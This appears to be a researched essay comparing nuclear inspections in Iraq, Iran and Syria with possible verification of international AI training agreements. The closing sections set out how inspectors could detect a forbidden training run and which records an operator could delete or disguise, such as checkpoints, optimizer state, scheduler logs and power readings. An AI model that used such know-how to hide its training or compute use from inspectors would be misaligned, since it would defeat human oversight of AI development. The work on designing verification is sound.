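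The inspectors asked Iraq to bring the convoy back. Iraq assembled a different one, and the inspectors spent two days documenting that it did not carry the equipment in their photographs.

### July to November: the desert, the furnace and the parking lot

As pressure for tougher sanctions grew, Iraq gave in on July 7 and declared that it had tried to enrich uranium with calutrons, with centrifuges and by chemical means. It handed over a list of equipment and locations, and also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. On July 18 the IAEA's board passed a resolution on the violation, the first such case under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

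Iraq had buried most of the calutron parts at scattered sites in the desert. It had tried to blow some of them up, but Thorne writes that the magnets' iron was too thick. The inspectors' explosives later failed on the largest cores too, so Iraqi workers under IAEA supervision spent weeks cutting them up at high temperature with oxygen. Iraq had also drained uranium solutions from tanks at Tarmiya into plastic bottles and buried the bottles in a field next to the plant.

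The IAEA's *Photo Gallery 2, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* shows steel ingots that, according to the caption, were equipment Iraq had melted down to hide it from inspectors. The caption does not include the place or year. Melting hides equipment more thoroughly than burial, because someone who finds the ingot cannot see what the object was. However, a furnace big enough for a 50-ton magnet core would have been hard to find.

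In July Iraq still denied any intention of building a bomb, and it had removed almost all the paper from its research and production sites. But on September 23 and 24, acting on intelligence, an inspection team of 45 searched two sets of offices in Baghdad at dawn and found central files. One set of offices was across the street from hotels the inspectors had used for months. The files included payrolls, purchasing records and calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material together. Iraqi forces then held the team in a parking lot for four days because it refused to return the documents. The team eventually left with about 70,000 pages. On October 14 Iraq admitted to research on nuclear weapons, and a week later it admitted that it had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

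In November inspectors also found that people had taken manufacturers' name tags off equipment and filed away serial numbers, according to the IAEA's (1991) report on the eighth inspection. Someone had painted over the supplier's details on one machine since the previous team examined it a few weeks earlier.

### What the samples showed

The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf handled nearly 900 samples from Iraq in 1991. The methods were cruder than today's. Inspectors wiped surfaces with filter paper, which chemists at Seibersdorf analyzed in bulk, and ordinary uranium in soil confused some of the results. Government laboratories in several countries also analyzed single particles, a method that Donohue and Zeisler, two scientists at Seibersdorf, found extremely useful. Most of the results below come from their 1992 article, *Dans les coulisses*.

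| Object or place | What inspectors took | What the laboratories found | How it fitted Iraq's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion sources from Tarmiya calutrons | Graphite scrapings | 0.71 percent uranium-235, the natural level | Agreed with the July declaration |
| Collector pockets from Tarmiya calutrons | Graphite scrapings | From 0.06 to 6.84 percent uranium-235 | Broadly agreed with the July declaration |
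| Solutions from five Tarmiya tanks | Liquid from the buried bottles | From 0.088 to 5.81 percent uranium-235 | Agreed with the July declaration |
| Glove box from Tuwaitha, buried in the desert | Swipes | Polonium-210 | Supported the seized documents on bomb research |
| Tuwaitha and its surroundings | Environmental samples | Uranium enriched to 93 percent, repeatedly | Iraq denied having any except known reactor fuel |
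| Equipment at Al Atheer | Swipes | No results yet in December 1991 | Iraq said it had never used the site for weapons research |

The graphite results are about as clear as such evidence gets, showing that natural uranium went into the machine and both enriched and very depleted uranium came out. But the laboratory had this evidence only because inspectors already had the pieces of the machine. The laboratory also could not use those pieces to confirm Iraq's statement that it had reached 17 percent enrichment in gram quantities and 45 percent in milligram quantities.

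Iraq had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. Chemists could date each sample's last separation to a month between October 1988 and December 1990 by measuring the americium that had built up since then. They could be this precise because americium forms quickly and they had far more material to measure than a uranium particle provides.

The inspectors already had a progress report from the Baghdad offices that described work on a device that uses polonium and beryllium to start the chain reaction in a bomb. Field detectors then picked up unusually strong radiation from a swipe of the glove box, and Seibersdorf identified polonium in it. Unlike uranium, this trace would have faded quickly. Half of any polonium-210 decays in about 138 days, so only about a ten-thousandth is left after five years.

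Only the 93 percent enriched uranium still contradicted Iraq's account after July. Iraq said it had never made or obtained any such material apart from the French-supplied fuel for its Tamuz-2 reactor. Inspectors had documents showing that Iraq had repeatedly tried to buy a reference sample of exactly that enrichment, but Iraq said the attempts had failed. It suggested that a disgruntled citizen had planted the uranium. The IAEA thought this highly unlikely, given how it had collected and analyzed the samples, and was still investigating in December. Contamination from the reactor fuel is an obvious possibility, since that fuel was also 93 percent enriched. The samples showed the uranium's isotopic composition but not its source, as at the Kalaye workshop in Iran a decade later.

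Laboratory analysis also cleared some suspicious objects. For example, a heavy gray metal cylinder that inspectors had linked to weapons research was probably tungsten carbide, a common material for machine tools.

### What gave Iraq away

In a 2002 article in the IAEA Bulletin, Donohue, a chemist, wrote that the samples contained uranium unlike any material Iraq had declared, some of it so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. According to the article, further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose the program.

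The dates do not fit this very well. Iraq made its declaration on July 7, but on July 11 the IAEA reported that it was still waiting for results from the suspected calutron sites, and named unusually depleted uranium as the sign to look for. A government laboratory may have had an answer earlier, but the other evidence was already strong. When the United States presented its case to the UN Security Council on June 26, it cited a former Iraqi nuclear official, the May inspection, Iraq's attempts to buy sensitive equipment, and photographs, but no laboratory result. The pictures from Fallujah came two days later.

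The engineer who fled probably mattered most at the start, because his account explained buildings that inspectors had already walked through without understanding them. Overhead images then showed where the discs were going. Neither source would have been enough alone, since a defector can invent things and a disc under a tarpaulin could be almost anything. Denial became hopeless once inspectors saw the machines on the trucks. Documents were the decisive evidence for the bomb design.

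The IAEA used the samples to check what Iraq said after it had confessed. Donohue and Zeisler also valued them because they showed no firm signs of further secret programs. Swipes might have exposed the calutrons eventually even if the trucks had got away, because uranium with only 0.06 percent uranium-235 would have been very hard to explain in a country that claimed not to enrich any. But Iraq would have gained months to bury or melt the rest of the equipment.

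Iraq's basic problem was that its finished machines were incriminating. Perricos remembers Iraqi officials passing off one or two magnets as physics equipment, but that story could not explain a convoy of 100 trucks. The same iron had attracted no attention while it was unfinished. A European foundry cast magnet cores for Iraq's electricity authority and for a middleman, and the IAEA accepted that the rough castings gave no clue to their use. Accelerators in a declared data center are more like those castings. Inspectors expect to find them there, so an operator who has trained a forbidden model on them has no reason to move them.

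## Demolished sites in Iran and Syria: where uranium was found and where it was not

Iraqi crews mostly hid equipment, but from late 2003 Iranian crews also demolished buildings where equipment had been used. The IAEA had information that Iran halted its coordinated weapons research, the AMAD Plan, at about that time. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), this information indicated that staff fully documented the work, then cleaned or threw out equipment and workplaces so that little would reveal the work's purpose. Iran denied that the plan had existed.

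More clean-ups followed in Iran and Syria, and the IAEA later took samples at all the sites below.

| Site | What crews removed | When | Samples taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavizan-Shian, Iran | All the buildings; they also leveled the ground | Late 2003 to 2004 | June 2004 | No nuclear material in soil or vegetation |
| Varamin, Iran | Most buildings, containers, surface soil | From 2004 | August 2020 | Anthropogenic uranium particles |
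| Dair Alzour, Syria | The ruins of a bombed building | Late 2007 | June 2008 | Many anthropogenic particles of natural uranium |
| A location linked to Dair Alzour | Large containers; they also landscaped the ground | 2008 | 2024 | Many anthropogenic particles of natural uranium |
| Parchin, Iran | Wall structures, part of a roof, five other structures, surface soil | From February 2012 | September 2015 | Two particles, too few to draw a conclusion |
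| Turquzabad, Iran | Containers, surface soil | Mid-2018 to January 2019 | February 2019 | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium particles |
| Marivan, Iran | Support buildings; later, two bunkers | From July 2019 | 2020, before the bunkers went | Anthropogenic particles, including depleted uranium |

### Lavizan-Shian: no uranium in the soil

Iran's Physics Research Centre opened at Lavizan-Shian in 1989. Iran told the IAEA that the center prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents and advised the Ministry of Defence. It said the center had stopped work in 1998 and that biological and applied physics institutes then used the site. Iran listed eleven of the center's activities but, citing security, would not list its equipment. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), outsiders became suspicious because the ministry had bought two whole-body counters. These machines measure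 radioactivity inside a person, and sites that handle nuclear material need them.

Iran cleared the site after November 2003. The demolition came up at the IAEA board's meeting in June 2004, and on June 22 the agency asked for access, according to the IAEA (2004). Inspectors arrived six days later.

Iran said that the Ministry of Defence had been in a dispute with the Municipality of Tehran and had been ordered to return the land, and it supplied supporting documents. The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) adds that the city took the land for an expressway, and by 2012 there was a park on the site. Even if Iran's account of the land is true, Iran could also have welcomed the demolition of the buildings.

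The IAEA reported in November 2004 that laboratories had analyzed soil and vegetation from the site and found no evidence of nuclear material. It warned that the razing made such material very difficult to detect in soil, and with the buildings gone, it could not verify what people had done there. Some later accounts are wrong about the sampling, including Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), who write in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the clean-up was so thorough that nobody could take environmental samples. They also report that Iran refused to show inspectors the rubble it had hauled away, which is probably where most of the dust from any indoor work went.

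Natural uranium from a workshop is also hard to detect in soil. At one part per million, a 100-gram scoop of ordinary soil already contains about 100 micrograms of uranium. In that scoop, 200,000 one-micrometer particles from the workshop would add only one microgram, with the same isotopic mix. A bulk analysis would miss them, so an analyst would have to find single grains and recognize them by their chemistry or shape. Depleted uranium at Colonie was much easier to detect because its isotopic mix differed from that of the uranium in the soil.

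A negative result at another Iranian site, Kolahdouz, was more reassuring because inspectors could also see the work going on there. In October 2003 they visited three locations at this industrial complex in western Tehran, which press reports had linked to enrichment. Their samples showed no sign of nuclear material.

Equipment connected with the Physics Research Centre survived elsewhere. In 2004 inspectors took swipe samples from the two whole-body counters and a trailer that had reportedly housed one of them, but Iran had not yet produced the other trailer. In January 2006 inspectors sampled vacuum equipment at a technical university. According to the IAEA (2008), Iran said the center's former head had bought it for the university in 1990 because he was good at procurement. In June 2006 the IAEA (2006) reported that the samples contained a few particles of natural and highly enriched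 uranium. Iran replied that nobody had acquired or used the equipment for nuclear work. A senior UN official told reporters that the uranium was not enriched enough for weapons, according to an AFP story in Energy Daily.

The link between these particles and Lavizan-Shian is too weak for them to serve as the missing evidence from the site. Arms Control Wonk says the equipment had been stored there, whereas the IAEA sampled it at the university and connected it to the center through the purchase. A footnote in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) attributes particles discussed in the agency's 2008 report to imported centrifuge parts. Contamination from imported parts was also a problem at the Kalaye workshop.

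### The uranium disc

The strongest evidence about Lavizan-Shian reached the IAEA 15 years after the demolition. By 2019 the agency had indications that someone in Iran had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003, but it did not know where. That July it sent Iran questions and supporting documents, including photographs, but Iran did not answer. The agency kept comparing the information it had and identified the place as Lavizan-Shian.

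In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran it had concluded that there had been ten uranium metal discs, weighing about 10 kilograms in all. It also concluded that people at Lavizan-Shian had drilled at least one of them to make metal flakes and had chemically processed the flakes at least twice. Inspectors had looked for that disc at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared site in Tehran where Iran had made similar ones. They could not identify it there, but they could not rule out that someone had melted it down and recast it.

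That laboratory's accounts later became evidence too. In 2015 the IAEA thought a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium was within the uncertainty of accounting and measurement. Iran then dissolved the laboratory's old waste and metal, declared as 302.7 kilograms of uranium, and inspectors checked the amount in March 2022. The waste had contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the gap in the accounts of Iran's metal production experiments, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran says the agency's results are wrong.

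According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA connected these findings in May 2025, when it concluded that the metal used at Lavizan-Shian was part of about 10 kilograms that the laboratory had made and Iran had not declared. The flakes went into explosively driven neutron sources, small devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. The agency could not say whether the rest of the metal had been used up, had been mixed into declared stocks or was still missing.

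The IAEA never went back to Lavizan-Shian for more samples. It decided another visit would have no value for verification because crews had cleared and leveled the site so thoroughly. In 2022 it also stopped pursuing the question of the disc. It explained in February 2025 that Iran was not providing information, the site was gone, and too much time had passed. The agency described the issue as "no longer outstanding", but Albright and colleagues stress that this does not mean it was resolved.

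Iran's mission wrongly objects that the IAEA closed the matter in 2004. The agency wrote in November of that year that it was still assessing Lavizan-Shian and waiting for information. The mission also objects that the agency has never provided documents to support its claims about the disc, but this conflicts with the agency's account of the photographs it sent in 2019.

### Parchin: more than three years of building work

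Satellite images showed Iran altering a suspected building and its surroundings at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Member states had told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran installed a large cylinder there and put up a building around it. The cylinder matched a published design for a chamber that could contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. The IAEA suspected hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives squeeze a dummy bomb core while fast instruments record whether the shock wave is symmetrical.

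The agency asked for access to this location in February 2012. Commercial satellite images from the following years appeared to show:

- covers over the main building;
- work on its outer walls, some of which crews removed, replaced or refurbished;
- the removal and replacement of part of its roof;
- large amounts of liquid running out of it;
- the demolition of five other buildings or structures;
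- scraping and landscaping over a wide area.

Iranian technicians finally took swipe samples in September 2015, an arrangement that critics disputed. The IAEA said it had made sure that the samples came from the right place and had maintained the chain of custody. When the agency's director general visited the building on September 20, there was no chamber in it. He saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

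The laboratories found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA mentioned them only in a footnote and judged that two were not enough to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. This caution was sensible because Iran has a uranium industry, and someone could have carried two particles in on a shoe or a tool.

The samples were more useful for checking Iran's explanation that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found neither explosives nor the precursors that would have indicated long-term storage. Years of washing and rebuilding could have removed those chemicals as well, so their absence is not strong evidence. But Iran could hardly make this argument without conceding that it had cleaned the building.

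Iran also produced an aerial photograph to contest the IAEA's satellite images. The IAEA then obtained more images from different sources, and these supported earlier indications that a large cylindrical object had been there in the summer of 2000. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that the works had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

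The success of the clean-up is hard to judge because nobody outside Iran knows how much uranium there was to remove. Hydrodynamic tests can use other dense metals in place of uranium, and the IAEA had information that Iran had made dummy components from high-density materials. According to the same assessment, Iran had used non-nuclear substitutes in two other parts of the program to avoid contamination. If it also used them at Parchin, there was no uranium to clean up. Albright and colleagues think that Iran tested some of the uranium-bearing neutron sources in the chamber. If so, the clean-up may have removed nearly all of a small amount of uranium.

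### Varamin and Turquzabad: containers that spread the dust

Workers at Varamin handled uranium as powder and in solution. The IAEA assesses that from 1999 to 2003 Iran ran a secret pilot plant there that milled uranium ore and converted it into oxide. The plant also made uranium tetrafluoride and hexafluoride on a laboratory scale. Crews demolished most of the buildings in 2004, scraped and landscaped the ground, and took away containers.

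In January 2020, the IAEA asked to take samples. Iran refused at first but agreed after a joint statement that August. The samples, taken 16 years after the demolition, still contained anthropogenic uranium particles consistent with the kind of conversion the agency suspected.

Iran said that the plant had made sodium sulfate, a common industrial chemical, until it became uneconomic in 2004, and that only one building had been altered. The IAEA replied that neither its satellite images from 1999 to 2004 nor its samples supported this account, and that the account did not explain the uranium. Iran's mission argued in 2025 that failing to find sodium sulfate does not prove that nobody produced it. This is a fair point, especially since sodium sulfate dissolves easily in water, but it does not explain the uranium that inspectors found.

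Albright and colleagues report that, according to the IAEA, workers measured the contamination on equipment and material from Varamin, sorted the items and packed them into 13 containers for shipping. They also noted which items were essential, and classed 5 of the containers that way. The equipment included small hexafluoride cylinders that were at least heavily contaminated, and possibly full.

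The IAEA believes that containers from Varamin eventually went to Turquzabad, an open-air storage yard in Tehran. Crews were already moving containers out when Israel publicly identified the yard as a secret nuclear store in September 2018. The agency's satellite images suggested that in the second half of 2018 crews dismantled some containers there and took others away intact. Crews began scraping and landscaping the site in early November. Inspectors asked Iran about the yard in January 2019 and took samples in February, within weeks of the work.

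The rushed clean-up left detectable uranium behind. The first analysis found several anthropogenic particles of natural uranium that might have come from conversion. In September 2020, the IAEA told Iran that further analysis of the same samples had found low-enriched uranium with detectable uranium-236, and slightly depleted uranium.

Chemical conversion does not change uranium's isotopes, so a plant that processed natural uranium could not have produced these enriched and depleted particles. The IAEA concluded that they must have come from another, unknown location. Their composition was similar to that of particles that inspectors had earlier traced to imported centrifuge parts. Such parts may be the source, but the similarity does not identify the location. The agency also concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both, but it does not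 know where the intact containers went.

Iran described Turquzabad as an ordinary industrial area with warehouses for detergents, food, textiles, tires and scrap. It said that a tenant had slightly altered the ground at the landlord's request before returning the property, and that workers had dismantled every container there. It showed the IAEA a video to demonstrate how quickly this can be done. Iran also objected that the alleged link to Varamin rested on one poor satellite image. The IAEA says the particles also support the link, but matching particles do not show which container they arrived in.

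### Marivan: particles with another possible source

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, had two areas. One had bunkers, and the IAEA believes Iran tested conventional explosives outdoors there in 2003. The other was a group of support buildings. In July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, satellite images showed these buildings being demolished. Iran refused a request for sampling in January 2020 but let inspectors in later that year, and they found anthropogenic uranium particles. The bunkers later disappeared as well.

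Iran said the support area had belonged to a mine, run by a foreign organization, that closed in 1994. It said a ministry sold the buildings in 2019 to a private buyer, who tore them down for scrap metal. It also said the bunkers had sheltered a bomb disposal unit, and that unknown people looted them after the inspectors' visit, after which Iran demolished the remains. Iran called the IAEA's photographs of the bunkers fabricated, although the agency said they matched both the satellite images and what its inspectors had seen there.

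The other country told the IAEA that Iran's information did not link the mining work to the depleted uranium particles. In 2023 Iran offered another possible explanation for the particles, and the agency accepted it as enough to stop pursuing the matter. The agency still believes that Iran carried out explosive experiments at Marivan in preparation for using neutron detectors, but it says only that Iran planned to use nuclear material there.

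In May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). This list does not match the particle results, since it includes Lavizan-Shian, where the soil showed no uranium, and omits Marivan, where inspectors found some. The agency did describe Marivan, Lavizan-Shian and Varamin as part of an undeclared structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. In a resolution that June, the board of the IAEA (2025) noted the conclusion about undeclared material and the lack of technically credible answers from Iran.

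### The sabotage claim

In 2022 Iran suggested that someone else had put the uranium at Varamin, Turquzabad and Marivan to incriminate it, but the IAEA reported that Iran had offered no evidence. According to Iran International, Iranian officials showed a senior IAEA official what they described as physical traces of tampering at Varamin and Turquzabad in May 2025 and promised more documents. They said they had no recording of the incident at Turquzabad because the cameras there were installed only after the site had appeared in the media.

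Planting particles is physically easy because an invisible amount would be enough. Israel had a motive and knew about Turquzabad at least five months before the inspectors took their samples. The isotopes cannot rule out planting, since a saboteur with access to contaminated Iranian equipment could have used dust from it.

But sabotage would explain only the particles, not why crews scraped the yard at Turquzabad before the samples were taken or why Iran's account of Varamin did not fit old satellite images. A saboteur would also have needed several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad and the right kind for a conversion plant at Varamin. Sabotage is possible, but much less likely than contamination from equipment that Iran had stored or used.

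Iran's broader complaint is harder to dismiss. Its mission says that the IAEA relies on documents and photographs from Israel, which has attacked Iranian facilities and killed Iranian scientists. If Israel had both forged the documents and planted the dust, the two kinds of evidence would agree without being independent. The commercial satellite images and the uranium accounting at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory are useful because Israel controlled neither.

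### Dair Alzour: uranium after an air strike

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria quickly cleared the ruins, leveled the ground and put up a new building. When IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008, they could not see the original structure, but their samples contained a significant number of natural uranium particles produced by human activity. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA considered this unlikely because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not fit uranium munitions.

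The particles were not enough to establish what the building had been. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very probably a nuclear reactor, relying heavily on the building's layout, cooling arrangements and other information. Syria denied that it was a reactor, as Rudaw notes.

In 2008 the agency had also asked to visit three other locations that it thought were connected with the reactor. Syria refused, and satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers soon after the request. Inspectors took samples from three related locations in 2024. According to Arms Control Today (2025), one of the three had a significant number of anthropogenic natural uranium particles, some of which were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Making fuel for a natural uranium reactor would require such a step, but the particles do not show that anyone finished making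 fuel or that any of it went to Dair Alzour.

The new Syrian government, which took power in December 2024, gave the agency unrestricted access to sites in June 2025. Finding no particles at the two other locations could mean that they were cleaned well, that the work there did not involve uranium, or that the suspicion was mistaken.

### Why some clean-ups failed

The table is a biased sample because it includes only sites that had already attracted suspicion. It leaves out any clean-up so successful that nobody asked for samples. The sites also differ in many ways, so the following explanations are inferences, not IAEA findings.

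Whether inspectors found uranium probably depended more on the amount of loose uranium at a site than on the amount of demolition. At Varamin, crews destroyed most of the buildings and scraped the ground, but the plant had milled ore and made powders for several years. At Lavizan-Shian, the only known uranium work was drilling a disc and processing the flakes. Careful bench work would release far less dust than milling. The Parchin result also fits if the tests there used little or no uranium.

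Turquzabad seems to be an exception, because nobody is known to have processed uranium in the yard. The uranium probably came from the containers. If they held contaminated equipment, workers who cut some of them up there in 2018 would have shaken dust loose just before other crews tried to scrape it away. Moving evidence from Varamin thus gave Iran a second site to clean, and the intact containers may since have contaminated a third.

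Inspectors found uranium particles at both Varamin and the Syrian location about 16 years after the clean-up, so waiting was of limited help in hiding the traces. The delay did give Iranian officials time to remove equipment, and it made it harder for the agency to establish what had happened.

Crews at Lavizan-Shian also did a more complete job than at most of the other sites. They removed every building, with all its ducts and cracks, before the IAEA asked to visit, so inspectors could sample only soil and plants. At Kalaye, Iran had only renovated the workshop, and swipes of the remaining surfaces revealed uranium. Removing the whole building doesn't always prevent detection, though. Syria did so at Dair Alzour, and the IAEA still found uranium there. The bombing may have scattered material beyond the area that Syrian crews cleaned.

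Better laboratories could also explain part of the difference. The Lavizan-Shian samples date from 2004, six years before the IAEA had its own large-geometry instrument, so a laboratory today might get a different result from the same soil. Nobody has tested this, because the agency decided that returning to the site would be pointless.

Of the sites in the table, Lavizan-Shian came closest to a successful clean-up. The clean-up deprived the IAEA of physical evidence, and the agency stopped pursuing the disc without learning where it was. But it did not protect Iran from the accusation, because photographs and other information had survived elsewhere. If the IAEA's information about the end of the AMAD Plan is right, Iran caused much of this problem by keeping a full record of the work it was cleaning up.

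## What a data center would have to hide

An operator who breaks a rule on AI training may have to hide a whole data center or only what its chips computed, and the two call for very different clean-ups. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs as separate violations, because an agreement could allow a data center and still forbid some of the work done in it.

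### Hiding that a data center exists

Concealing a data center is much like concealing a hall of calutrons, the huge magnetic machines that Iraq moved around by truck and buried in 1991. Both contain heavy equipment that uses a lot of electricity and is hard to explain at an undeclared site.

The computing equipment at the largest sites can draw more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that this equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, an Anthropic and Amazon site, and about 946 at Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators and 440,000 of the newer GB300s, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a report on a Chinese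 news site. These chip counts come from the site's owner, but they fit Epoch's estimate, since dividing that estimate by the number of chips gives about 1.7 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72 that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 7,600 racks, weighing more than 10,000 tonnes in total. Emptying it would take over 500 truckloads of 20 tonnes each, compared with about 100 trucks in the convoy that exposed Iraq's concealment near Fallujah.

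A forbidden run may not need a site this large, though. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would match the peak performance of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the run would take:

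- about two and a half days on the whole of Colossus 2;
- about 50 days on 5 percent of it;
- about nine months on 5,000 of the same chips, which would draw around 9 megawatts.

Many models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens these times.

This is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Several sites with around 5,000 chips each could also share one large run. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a chip is easier to follow from the factory than to find later. Their simplest method is for inspectors to visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. States willing to let inspectors in could start immediately.

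A count is only reliable if the servers are real. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro diverted servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China and showed the company's auditors thousands of non-working replicas instead. Some of the replicas were allegedly shown again at a U.S. Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that one defendant pleaded guilty in October 2026, Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the third man has not appeared in court, and the company is not a defendant.

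This is the closest real case to sanitizing a data center, but those inspectors were trying to find out where the chips were, not what they had computed.

### Hiding what a known data center did

The operator of a declared data center has no need to move anything, whereas the crews at the razed sites in Iran and Syria were removing things that should not have been there.

A declared centrifuge plant is a closer comparison, since its operator could use the same machines to make highly enriched uranium. However, particles of that uranium have a different isotopic signature from the declared product. A permitted training run and a forbidden one may differ only in how long they lasted or what data they used.

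Wasil and colleagues expect a visit to a data center to reveal its size and whether the hardware follows the rules. To detect a forbidden run, they think inspectors would probably also need chips that log their own activity. Inspectors could also look for evidence at the developer's offices by interviewing staff, auditing documents and training transcripts, and possibly reviewing code.

Scher and Thiergart describe bookkeeping that resembles the IAEA's audits of nuclear material. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors check the entries, partly by repeating some of the work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

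This standard is hard to meet at a very large site. The run in the example above would use about 33 million chip-hours at Colossus 2, or 0.7 percent of the chip-hours available there in a year. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of that year's chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. So even an honest operator has many unused chip-hours, and would need some way to prove that they were unused.

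### What a training run leaves on the operator's systems

A large run produces many files and measurements, and an inspector could learn much more from some than from others. The descriptions below cover typical practice, but operators vary.

| Item | What it is | What it would show an inspector | What inference leaves instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The model itself | That the operator has a model of a certain size | The same file |
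| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights from different points in the run | That the weights changed, and usually when | No new copies, because the weights stay fixed |
| Optimizer state | Running averages that guide the next change to each weight | That somebody trained this model and could resume | Nothing |
| Training data | Text or other material, prepared for the model to read | What the model could have learned from, and roughly how much | Users' prompts and the model's replies |
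| Code and settings | The training program and the values chosen for the run | The planned number of weights and tokens, and so the planned computation | Code that runs the model but does not adjust it |
| Job-scheduler records | A log of which jobs used which chips, and when | Chip-hours, dates and user accounts | Often many smaller jobs, in numbers that follow customer demand |
| Network telemetry | Automatic measurements of traffic between machines | Regular, heavy exchanges across all the chips in a run | Heavy traffic mostly within small groups of chips |
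| Power telemetry | Automatic readings from chips, racks or rooms | When the chips were busy, and how busy | Levels that often follow customer demand |

A model's finished weights are weak evidence that the data center trained it. They could have come from a training run in another country, much as the highly enriched uranium particles at the Kalaye workshop in Tehran probably came in on imported centrifuge parts. A series of checkpoints from the training run is stronger evidence, particularly if the dates in the files match the scheduler's record of a large job.

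Optimizer state is the item in the table most specific to training. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight, based on a running average of earlier changes. A file of these averages has no use in inference and hardly any purpose except to continue training. But optimizer state usually isn't kept long, since it takes up several times as much space as the weights. Inspectors could conclude little from its absence, because a company with nothing to hide may delete it when training ends.

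If the rule caps computation, the most direct evidence of whether a data center complied is the log of its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. The log may show one job that held thousands of chips for weeks and restarted from a checkpoint whenever a machine failed. Inspectors can multiply the number of chips by the hours to estimate the most computation the job could have used. They still need the code or the data to tell whether the job trained a language model or simulated the weather.

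Traffic between chips is a good way to tell training from inference, because training produces far more of it. In a large training run, several copies of the model usually process different data at the same time. After each batch, they have to combine their gradients, the calculated corrections to every weight. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, the gradients take up about two terabytes per copy. A thousand-token reply to a user takes up only a few kilobytes.

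Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent forbidden training as well as detect it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything outside. The slow connection could easily carry text replies but would be far too slow for gradients. They think inspectors could enforce such a limit by visiting and monitoring the hardware, without seeing any of the operator's code. Progress in distributed training, where distant groups of chips work on one model, could make the limit less effective.

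They are less confident about power readings. They think it would be difficult to classify work from its power use, because an operator trying to avoid detection has a strong incentive to make one kind of work resemble another. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the actual power use of each kind of work at that site.

Reinforcement learning makes all of these distinctions less clear. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Much of the computation is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts. The scheduler and power records of such a run may therefore look more like those of a chatbot service than the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about pre-training, in which a model learns from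 a huge body of data, but they warned that agreements might later have to cover inference and the training that follows pre-training.

The items in the table do poorly on the first of the five tests, whether the operator leaves a trace involuntarily, because they are mostly records that the operator can choose whether to keep.

### How much there is to delete

The full training state of a trillion-weight model is much larger than its two terabytes of weights, because a common training method needs up to 16 bytes for every weight:

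- 2 bytes for the copy of the weight that the chips use in most of the arithmetic;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that very small changes do not disappear in rounding;
- 8 bytes for two running averages in the optimizer.

That makes 16 terabytes. A saved checkpoint is usually somewhat smaller because the software can leave out the gradients and recalculate them. The largest data center hard drives hold about 30 terabytes, so a single drive could store the entire state, although operators normally spread it over several to save and load it faster.

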